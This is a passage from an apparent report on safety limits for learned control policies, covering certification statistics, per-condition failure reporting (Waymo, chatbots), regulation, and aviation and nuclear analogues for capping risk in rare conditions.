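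In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test a new policy before it acts in the real world. They train it in simulation, then estimate its real-world cost from episodes recorded under the current, safe policy. They use importance weights, so each recorded cost counts more if the new policy would have been more likely than the current one to take the same actions, and less if it would have been less likely.

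Tangri and Calliess's bound works like a series of bets against the claim that the new policy's average cost is above the limit. The bettor's capital grows after low-cost episodes and shrinks after high-cost ones. If the claim is true, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The operator can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the capital reaches that level, which the fixed 598-night test does not allow. For a long series of updates, they divide the total permitted error into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These shares never add up to more than the whole, so the operator doesn't have to know in advance how many policies the fleet will try.

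On three simulated benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators, the method stayed within its permitted error and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older high-confidence method was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. Constrained policy optimization, trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit.

The weights cause two problems in rare conditions. If the current policy never drives fast in the rain, its records contain no evidence about it, and the guarantee does not apply. The method also has to cap the weights, and when the cap takes effect it lowers the estimated cost, which can make a policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking that the capped weights still average 1.

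A higher cap on the weights avoids the bias but needs more data. By the paper's formula, certifying that a policy meets the budget of 0.001, with a 5% chance of error, takes at least 6,000 recorded episodes if weights can't exceed 1 and 60,000 if they can reach 10, even when the policy never fails. The certified failure rate is again an average over starting conditions, so the new policy could pass even if most of the failures the budget allows happened on rainy nights.

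*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found such a gap in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Each forecast came with a range, and the ranges should contain the true outcome at a stated rate. For all patients combined, they did. But a standard method fell short of that rate in 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk subgroup, model and error level. Calibrating each subgroup separately did not reliably help. Among patients with two copies of the same variant of the APOE gene, ranges meant to contain the true outcome 95% of the time did so only 58% of the time.

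## Reporting results by condition

After measuring the failure rate in each condition, the fleet's operator has to present the results to people who did not run the tests, such as a regulator, an insurer or a city deciding whether to allow the service. The average alone would mislead them, but a short table of failure rates by condition can prevent that.

### A report for the delivery fleet

Suppose the operator tests 20,000 episodes as they come and records 20 failures.

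| Context | Episodes | Share of episodes | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18,000 | 90% | 9 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 45% |
| Dry night | 1,600 | 8% | 0 | 0% | 0.19% | 0% |
| Rainy night | 400 | 2% | 11 | 2.75% | 4.5% | 55% |
| All | 20,000 | 100% | 20 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 100% |

The operator adds these notes:

- The shares match the dispatch log for the past twelve months. The weather for each trip comes from the nearest weather station.
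- The operator chose the contexts before the first test trip and has not changed them.
- Only 25 trips took place on rainy nights with standing water on the road. None failed, but the upper bound is 11%, so there is too little data to judge. The fleet has made no trips in snow.
- Every trip used the same version of the driving software.

Rainy nights stand out even after allowing for chance, since the matching 95% lower bound is about 1.5%, or 15 times the 0.1% budget. Dry nights had no failures, but their upper bound is twice the daytime one because the sample was much smaller. The observed average equals the budget, but its upper bound is 0.15%, so the test does not show that the fleet meets even its average budget. Showing that would have required 12 or fewer failures.

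The table needs the counts as well as the percentages. A rate of 2.75% could come from 11 failures in 400 trips or from 1,100 in 40,000, and readers need the counts to check the bound. With the shares, they can also recompute the average for a wetter winter. The note on standing water matters because readers can easily take a missing row to mean there is no danger.

### Waymo's rates by city and type of crash

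Among operators of driverless cars, Waymo comes closest to publishing such a table. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from IIHS, the insurers' research institute where Teoh and colleagues work, says that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Without that mileage, nobody outside those companies can calculate how often their cars crash.

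Waymo gives these rates of crashes with any reported injury through June 2026. The human benchmark is adjusted to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
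| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Headlines report the last column, but it ranks the cities differently from the rates. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, yet the reduction relative to human drivers looks smaller in Phoenix because they crash less there too. Someone checking a limit on conditional cost needs the rates, because the comparison with human drivers only shows whether replacing them would reduce injuries.

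Austin has the lowest rate in this table but had the highest in the earlier study by Teoh and colleagues, which covered crashes serious enough to report to the police. The two measures differ, so the change doesn't prove that Waymo's driving in Austin improved. In its release, IIHS put Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate and noted that the sample was relatively small, but didn't mention that it was two crashes. With that sample, a 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

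Waymo also divides its crashes by type. Compared with the human benchmark, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (15 against an expected 404), but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes (88 against 169). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. This breakdown helps engineers see what still needs fixing, but it can't replace a breakdown by context, because the type of a crash is part of the outcome. Trips can't be sorted by crash type in advance, so there is no count of trips for each type from which to calculate a crash rate.

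### Freeways and construction closures

Waymo's best-known safety figure, the 82%, covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to report freeways separately once it has more. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, so the ban applied to a kind of road that the figure leaves out.

Sataua reports that on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. It had already done so once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and had begun restoring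 the service in late July. According to the department, Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes the company made between the two pauses.

A useful freeway row would count the construction closures that the cars encountered and the ones they wrongly entered. A row for injury crashes would not have revealed the problem, because nobody was hurt, according to Waymo. Only part of the count of wrongful entries is public. Three wrongful entries would be alarming if the cars had encountered 60 closures that month, but much less so if they had encountered 60,000.

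### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

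Waymo noticed the first case on September 22, developed a fix in October and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions five further incidents in November that Austin's school district reported to the regulator. By early January the district had counted about two dozen in all, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) adds that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

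A sensible breakdown of results can miss such a problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car with nobody inside that stopped for a school bus in Austin one morning in January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. It was daylight, the sky was clear and the road was dry, so a table of results by light and weather would count this trip under the easiest conditions.

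The investigators have not yet determined the cause. But testing the driving software alone could not have measured the risk that remote staff would give a wrong answer, so tests have to include them.

Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. To support the claim, the company would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally, with matching figures for human drivers. According to the recall filing, Waymo's safety board reviewed human rates, but the filing does not give them.

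Even the number of incidents varies by source. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, but the district's own count for Austin was already higher ten months earlier. The article also quotes Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and an incident can occur without a citation, as in the first case that Waymo identified.

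The software history is also a reason to report results by version. The fault described in the recall lasted about two months, which account for a small part of the mileage behind the 82% figure. Waymo generally pools all its driverless miles and points out that dividing them reduces statistical power. That objection is fair for rare injuries but weaker for illegal passes of school buses, which were common enough in autumn 2025 for Waymo's engineers to notice a rising rate.

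### Crashes by light and weather

Waymo publishes no crash rates by light or weather. It explains that human mileage is available only as an annual average, so it can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. This prevents a fair comparison with human drivers, but Waymo could still publish its own rates. Calculating a conditional cost requires only Waymo's own crashes and miles in each condition, and the company says it monitors its mileage constantly.

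Without the miles driven in each condition, outsiders can only compare the share of crashes that happened in each one. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean Waymo's risk is higher in the dark, since its taxis may drive more at night.

Overall, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Crashes in the dark, divided by all miles driven, come to about 0.52 per million for Waymo and 1.08 for humans. Waymo's crash rate in the dark could therefore be higher than the human rate only if Waymo drove less than half as large a share of its miles in the dark as humans did. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, although the calculation is based on 26 crashes. The same reasoning is of little use for wet roads, where Waymo had two crashes.

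The best-known result on light is the opposite. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 Californian accidents involving highly automated cars with five accidents of human drivers at the same or a similar place, controlling for day of the week and time of day. The odds that an accident had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated cars (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79). The odds ratio for rain was 0.335.

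Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the first figure as a higher risk at dawn and dusk, perhaps because changing light confuses the sensors. Their design can't establish that because it includes only accidents, so the ratio describes the mix of accidents rather than how often they occur. Suppose automated cars crashed 90% less than human drivers in most light and 50% less at dawn and dusk. If both groups did the same share of their driving at dawn and dusk, the odds ratio would be 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, even though the automated cars were safer in both conditions.

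The raw data add to the doubt about the matched results because they show the opposite pattern for both dawn or dusk and rain. In the full set of 2,100 accidents, 3.5% of those involving automated vehicles happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of those involving human drivers. For rain, the shares were 11% and 5%. The full set also includes cars with driver assistance, which the matched analysis leaves out, so the two sets of figures need not agree. Even so, the 5.25 figure is far from enough to establish a failure rate in poor light.

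*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how much crash comparisons depend on definitions. Jang used a language model to sort federal crash narratives by type and compared 2021–2024 crashes of driverless cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers. When a crash counted as serious if any vehicle was towed, the share of serious crashes that happened while reversing appeared to be 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, none of the driverless cars' reversing crashes qualified as serious. Fleet operators tow their own cars whenever the cars can't continue driving themselves, even after minor damage, so the first definition partly measured company policy.

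Two differences held under every definition Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. Operators would also do well to report only results that hold under several reasonable definitions. Jang's results are shares of crashes, so they cannot show whether any limit was met.

### Chatbot users in crisis

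Chatbot developers have started to publish how often difficult conversations occur. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people every week.

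The choice of unit affects how common a problem appears. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the figure for users, even though the message figure covered a broader range of signs. The rate per message can be lower because someone in crisis may also send many ordinary messages in the same week. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations.

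These figures all estimate how common a condition is, p(z) in the notation used for the fleet. They don't measure how often the chatbot responds badly in that condition. An average budget gives little protection when the condition is this rare. If 0.15% of conversations involved suicidal planning and the budget allowed harm in 0.1% of all conversations, the chatbot could mishandle two-thirds of the conversations about suicidal planning and stay within budget, provided it did no harm elsewhere.

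OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult exchanges about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million people, because OpenAI picked the exchanges for their difficulty. Estimating the real failure rate would take a random sample of actual crisis conversations, which raises serious privacy questions. OpenAI also gave no breakdown by age or language, so readers can't tell whether teenagers or people writing in less common languages get worse answers.

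Sharma and colleagues broke their results down by topic. Developers could publish a table like the fleet's, with topics as the rows and harmful answers as the failures. But the classifier that assigns the topics and judges the answers makes mistakes. If a condition occurs in 0.076% of conversations and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones, the false alarms would outnumber the true cases. The table would also need to include the classifier's error rates.

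### Legal duties to report by group

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the instructions that accompany a *high-risk* AI system, a category that includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The provider must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, and must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. The second duty is closer to the fleet's problem because rain at night is such a circumstance.

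Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A provider should confirm which date applies to its product. Article 13 does not apply directly to road vehicles, which come under separate EU approval rules, or to a general chatbot that nobody uses for a high-risk purpose.

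In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of medical devices with AI report performance for subgroups of patients, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity, and across clinical sites and equipment. Such guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions from the agency.

Reporting results by demographic subgroup is a sensible minimum, but it would not have revealed that the chest X-ray model did worst on patients without a chest drain.

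Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend also requiring them to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised operation listed separately. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every operator, but not by light or weather. The reports would also not cover a car that drives into a construction closure without hitting anything.

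### How a breakdown can mislead

An operator can choose rows that hide a bad result. Suppose the fleet reported its 20 failures by day of the week. Each row would have about 2,900 trips and three failures, and every rate would be near 0.1%. The table would be accurate, but it would hide the effect of rain. A regulator can prevent this by naming some of the rows itself or by asking for the raw records. Having the operator choose the rows in advance isn't enough if it already suspects which rows would reveal the problem.

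Readers can also mistake chance variation for a real change. If the next 400 rainy nights produced seven failures instead of 11, the operator might announce a 36% improvement. But if the true rate had stayed the same, seven or fewer failures would still occur about 14% of the time. Similarly, a jump from 11 to 15 could lead to an expensive investigation even though nothing had changed. Printing the bounds next to the rates helps if people look at them.

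A table of results by condition also doesn't limit the risk. The fleet's operator could publish a failure rate of 2.75% on rainy nights every year and keep driving fast in the rain, because the average budget permits it. Publication puts pressure on the operator only if someone else can respond, such as a customer who chooses another service or a regulator who can suspend this one. A customer can wait for better weather, but a pedestrian has no such choice, and a chatbot user in crisis is unlikely to have read the table.

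## Deciding which limits to require before deployment

A regulator who learns that the fleet fails on 2.75% of rainy nights still has to decide whether to allow that failure rate. Capping it would protect the people near the vehicles on those nights, but can leave more people hurt overall than applying the same effort elsewhere.

### Total harm

If every failure does the same amount of harm and the operator knows the true mix of contexts, the average cost times the number of trips is the expected total harm. An injury on a rainy night is then as bad as one on a sunny afternoon, so a defender of the average sees no reason to give more weight to preventing the rainy-night injury.

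On this view a cap can be a poor use of resources. Adding a cap of 0.005 costs the fleet 3.5% of its extra reward. The operator could give up exactly the same reward by tightening the average budget to 0.00079 and leaving the contexts alone. Per 100,000 trips, the failures would be:

| Rule | Day | Dry nights | Rainy nights | Total | Rainy-night rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget of 0.001 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 100 | 0.0275 |
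| Same budget plus a cap of 0.005 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 0.005 |
| Average budget of 0.00079, no cap | 45 | 0 | 34 | 79 | 0.017 |

For the same loss of reward, the tighter budget prevents 16 more failures than the cap. The cap prevents fewer because it moves fast driving from rainy nights to dry ones, where the operator gains less reward per failure.

The same applies to engineering effort. Suppose the operator of the capped fleet can do only one of two projects. Better daytime software would prevent a third of daytime failures, or 15 per 100,000 trips. A perfect rain sensor would prevent every rainy-night failure, but that is only 10 per 100,000 trips.

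Supporters of automated vehicles often base their case on total deaths. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) call fewer fatalities central to the case for the technology. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation quantified the argument in 2017 by comparing allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Starting earlier saved more lives in nearly every future they modelled.

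However, this argument supports reducing the average, and a fixed budget doesn't do that. If the daytime software prevented a third of daytime failures and engineers then retrained the fleet under the original budget of 0.001 with no cap, the fleet would drive fast on every rainy night and on one dry night in eight, and the total would return to 100 failures. Someone who cares about total harm therefore has to lower the budget each time the system improves.

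### Individual exposure

The total also leaves out how the failures are distributed among people. Suppose each trip puts one person at risk, and the 100,000 trips are spread over 1,000 people, 100 trips each. If everyone faces the same mix of weather, each person has about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

Now suppose the same 20 people take all 2,000 rainy-night trips, perhaps because they are night-shift workers in a wet part of the city. Each of them has a 94% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.9725^100), and everyone else has a 4.5% chance. The expected total is 100 failures in both cases.

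Under the tighter average budget, each of the 20 people still faces an 82% chance of a failure. The cap reduces that to 39%, but raises the chance for each of the other 980 from 4.5% to 8.3%. Whether this is worth 16 more failures in total is a moral question. The answer depends partly on who gains from the fast driving and whether the 20 people could reasonably avoid it.

The average also has a practical weakness. The total-harm argument holds only if the assumed mix of contexts is right, and that mix can change, as in the wet season described earlier.

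### Risk shifted to vulnerable groups

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, is a prominent critic of relying on totals to judge safety. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every remaining victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this despite the lower total.

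The example is vivid, but it combines concentrated harm with reckless driving, and many people would object to the recklessness alone. Koopman's other hypothetical separates the two better. In it, robotaxis eliminate their wealthy passengers' risk of death by shifting danger to pedestrians, whose risk triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died in 2022, so deaths would come to roughly 22,600, a little over half of today's total traffic deaths.

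Koopman calls a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic a "risk hot spot". One of his examples is a vehicle that fails to drive more cautiously in high-risk places such as school zones, which is close to what the fleet does in the rain. He proposes that a vehicle should have to meet every one of a set of separate requirements, including that it is no worse than human drivers overall and that no identifiable group of road users faces a substantial increase in risk.

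Koopman and Widen agree that lower net harm is highly desirable, but warn that overemphasising it will probably backfire on the industry by eroding public trust. Their warning is largely a prediction about public acceptance, which someone who judges safety by total harm could accept without thinking the public is right. That person would still have a reason to accept caps, because a backlash that halts deployment also leads to deaths. Koopman concedes that meeting the other requirements may at first save somewhat fewer lives.

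Real evidence of such hot spots is weaker than the hypothetical examples. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) points out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents (15%) that San Francisco's fire department recorded took place in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district. The slide doesn't give the district's share of robotaxi driving or of fire calls, so we can't tell from it whether the rate there was unusually high.

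A cap is a better way to limit what any one group has to bear than a single average that counts failures in the rain more heavily. Koopman rejects weighted scores because they allow one group's safety to be traded for another's, as happens with the fleet. If a rainy-night failure counts for less than 1.67 ordinary ones, the optimiser still puts the fleet's night-time risk in the rain. Above 1.67, the fleet never drives fast in the rain and takes the risk on dry nights, where the failure rate jumps from 0 to 0.0069. No weight produces a moderate rate in both conditions.

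### How aviation combines the two

Aircraft regulators have for years required both kinds of limit for some systems. US rule 25.1309 covers the systems of large passenger aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised it in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the rule, failures with more severe effects must be less likely. *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal for the revision, gives the usual limits per flight hour as about 10^−5 for a "major" failure condition and 10^−7 for a "hazardous" one. The customary limit for a catastrophic one is 10^−9. The rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

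These probabilities are averages over all flights by a type of aircraft, so they can hide the risk on a flight that begins with a *latent failure*, one that nobody detects when it happens. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit and the contaminated valve together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died.

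Expert groups had proposed different remedies for different systems, so the FAA (2006) asked a working group of manufacturers and regulators to develop a common approach. The group's 2010 report to the FAA defines *specific risk* as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". The group was most concerned with flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. In the terms used for the fleet, a latent failure is a context and the specific risk is its conditional cost.

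A draft circular attached to the report works through an example in which drive shafts move the flaps on an aircraft's two wings, and an electronic monitor intervenes if the flaps get out of line. A shaft breaks with probability 10^−7 per flight hour. The monitor fails with probability 10^−5 per flight hour, and nobody notices until the next inspection. If both fail, the result is catastrophic.

The average limit of 10^−9 allows 2,000 flight hours between inspections. The monitor is broken for about 1% of that time on average. While it is broken, the risk is 10^−7, which is 100 times the average limit. This is the ceiling d/p, with d = 10^−9 and p = 0.01. By the end of the interval, there is a one-in-50 chance that the aircraft is flying without a working monitor. The draft's additional limit of one in 1,000 on that chance reduces the interval to 100 hours.

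The 2024 rule contains a similar limit. Its paragraph (b)(5) applies to any catastrophe that takes two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer has to show three things:

- It is impractical to make the design more tolerant of faults, for example by adding another backup or a monitor that reveals the hidden failure.
- Once any single latent failure has occurred, the average probability that later failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", or at most about 10^−5 per flight hour.
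- For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1,000. For one latent failure, the manufacturer multiplies its failure rate by the longest time it could go unnoticed, usually the time between inspections.

The 10^−5 limit restricts how dangerous a flight with a hidden failure can be, and the 1/1,000 limit restricts how common such flights are. The average limit is still necessary because a design exactly at both of the other limits would spend about one hour in 2,000 with the hidden failure, giving an average risk of 5 × 10^−9, five times what the average limit allows. In the flap example, though, the average limit is the lenient one.

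The working group chose 10^−5 because typical components already achieve it, and a stricter value could force manufacturers to redesign systems with good safety records. Existing aircraft also rarely exceeded the 1/1,000 limit. Neither number comes from a calculation of how much risk a passenger should accept. The group saw consistency across systems as the main benefit of the limits and identified no measurable gain in safety. The FAA saw a greater need for the limits. It found past cases, such as a hidden fault in a fire-extinguisher switch, in which one more failure could have caused a disaster.

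Two disputes over the rule's wording are useful for anyone drafting a cap. The working group proposed a probability "on the order of 1/1000", which would have let manufacturers argue for slightly higher values. The FAA and its Canadian counterpart objected that this defeated the purpose of a clear limit, and the final rule omits the phrase. The FAA also wanted to apply the 1/1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, complained that this would include failures that became serious only if three or four others also occurred. The FAA moved the broader requirement into its guidance and kept the binding limit for catastrophes caused by two failures.

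The rule also lets manufacturers avoid a separate duty to eliminate latent failures or shorten the time they stay hidden. To do this, they assume that the failure has already happened and show that the system still meets the ordinary limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions. The equivalent for the fleet would be to meet the average budget of 0.001 counting only rainy nights.

Averaging over flight hours can also hide risk. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during the six minutes of landing, at a rate of 10^−7 per hour. On a ten-hour flight, the average is 10^−9 per flight hour, although the rate during landing is 100 times as high. The working group recognised this problem, but thought it unfair to hold systems that matter only briefly to the full hourly limit during those minutes.

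Aircraft differ from a learned policy in two ways that limit the comparison. Engineers can often estimate an aircraft component's failure rate from years of service records, which a new version of the driving software doesn't have. A mechanic can also find and replace a broken monitor, whereas a fleet operator can respond to bad weather only by changing how the vehicles drive or keeping them off the road.

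### Maintenance at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants face a similar problem when they take safety equipment out of service for repair. The federal maintenance rule requires the operator to assess and manage the added risk before the work starts. For long-run average risk, regulators use a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

NUMARC 93-01, the industry's guidance on the rule, also gives thresholds for each temporary combination of equipment out of service. Under it, operators should think carefully before entering a combination with a core-damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year. They should not normally enter one that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage over its full duration. A plant at 1 in 1,000 per year adds about 2.7 in a million each day, so it would reach the second threshold in less than four days, while its yearly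 average would hardly change.

The fleet could also use a threshold like that. A cap of 0.005 limits the risk of each rainy-night trip, but not the number of such trips in one neighbourhood during a wet month. Limiting the expected failures per neighbourhood would also restrict the number of trips.

### Refusing to operate on rainy nights

An operator might avoid the argument by not driving on rainy nights. If nothing else changed, this would eliminate 55 of the 100 failures. But if engineers retrain the fleet under the same average budget, most of the benefit disappears.

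If the fleet refuses trips on rainy nights, days make up 91.8% of the remaining trips and dry nights 8.2%. Daytime driving uses 0.00046 of the budget, which leaves 0.00054 for dry nights. The fleet can then drive fast on about two thirds of dry nights, which raises the dry-night failure rate from 0 to 0.66%. Of every 100,000 requests, the fleet accepts 98,000 and fails on 98. Refusing rainy-night trips therefore prevents two failures per 100,000 requests.

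To keep the benefit, the operator has to lower the average budget to 0.00046 at the same time, or cap the failure rate on dry nights.

Refusal also affects the people who wanted the trip. If human drivers take over the 2,000 rainy-night trips and fail on 1% of them, there will be 20 failures instead of the fleet's 55. But a fleet capped at 0.005 would have had only 10, so refusing the trips would do more harm than driving them carefully. For a chatbot, ending every conversation with a user in crisis could leave that person with no help. Transferring the conversation to a trained person may be much better, if one is available.

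The delivery fleet has an even simpler fallback. Slow driving never fails, so refusing rainy-night trips would be no safer than driving them slowly. Real fallbacks are seldom perfect, and the operator has to count the harm they do. Koopman mentions robotaxis that stop in a traffic lane to reduce their own risk and end up blocking emergency vehicles. A vehicle caught by rain halfway through a trip needs somewhere safe to stop or a tested way to finish the journey.

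### A decision procedure

The choice of limits depends mostly on the harm a failure does, who is exposed to it, and what the system can achieve in its worst conditions. A regulator or operator can work through it in this order:

1. **Calculate the ceiling d/p for each condition that matters.** If even that rate would be tolerable, an average budget is enough. A failure rate of 5% on rainy nights might be acceptable if a failure only meant a late parcel. It would not be if a failure meant an injured pedestrian.
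2. **Set a cap from the exposure of the people most affected.** Suppose they meet the condition n times a year and should have at most a probability q of one or more failures. The cap is then u = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n). With q = 10%, this gives 0.005 for 20 rainy-night trips a year and 0.001 for 100. If those people don't benefit from the system, their present risk is a sensible upper limit.
3. **Check that the cap is achievable.** If the most careful policy available still exceeds it, compare the fallback with refusing service, including what people would do instead, and choose the one that does less harm.
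4. **Use context-CVaR where nobody can list the dangerous conditions.** It suits conditions that vary continuously, such as rainfall, or that arise from many combinations of attributes. The tail share α should be no larger than the share of the smallest group that needs protection. Known hazards should still have their own caps.
5. **Keep the average budget as well.** It limits total harm, which a generous cap in a common condition does not. The operator should lower it whenever the fleet stops serving a dangerous condition or becomes safer.
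6. **Require evidence before opening each condition.** A cap of 0.005 takes 598 failure-free rainy-night trips to demonstrate with 95% confidence. Until then, the system should use its fallback there or not operate.

For the delivery fleet, suppose a failure means a minor injury and nobody is exposed to more than 20 rainy-night trips a year. The ceiling of 0.05 is too high, so the fleet needs a cap, and 0.005 keeps each person's yearly risk from those trips below 10%. The average budget stays at 0.001. The fleet can start running on rainy nights immediately if it drives slowly, but slow trips provide no evidence about fast ones. The 598 trips must therefore use the policy the operator wants to release, on a wet test track or with a safety driver ready to take over. If the driver takes over to prevent a crash, the trip counts as a failure.
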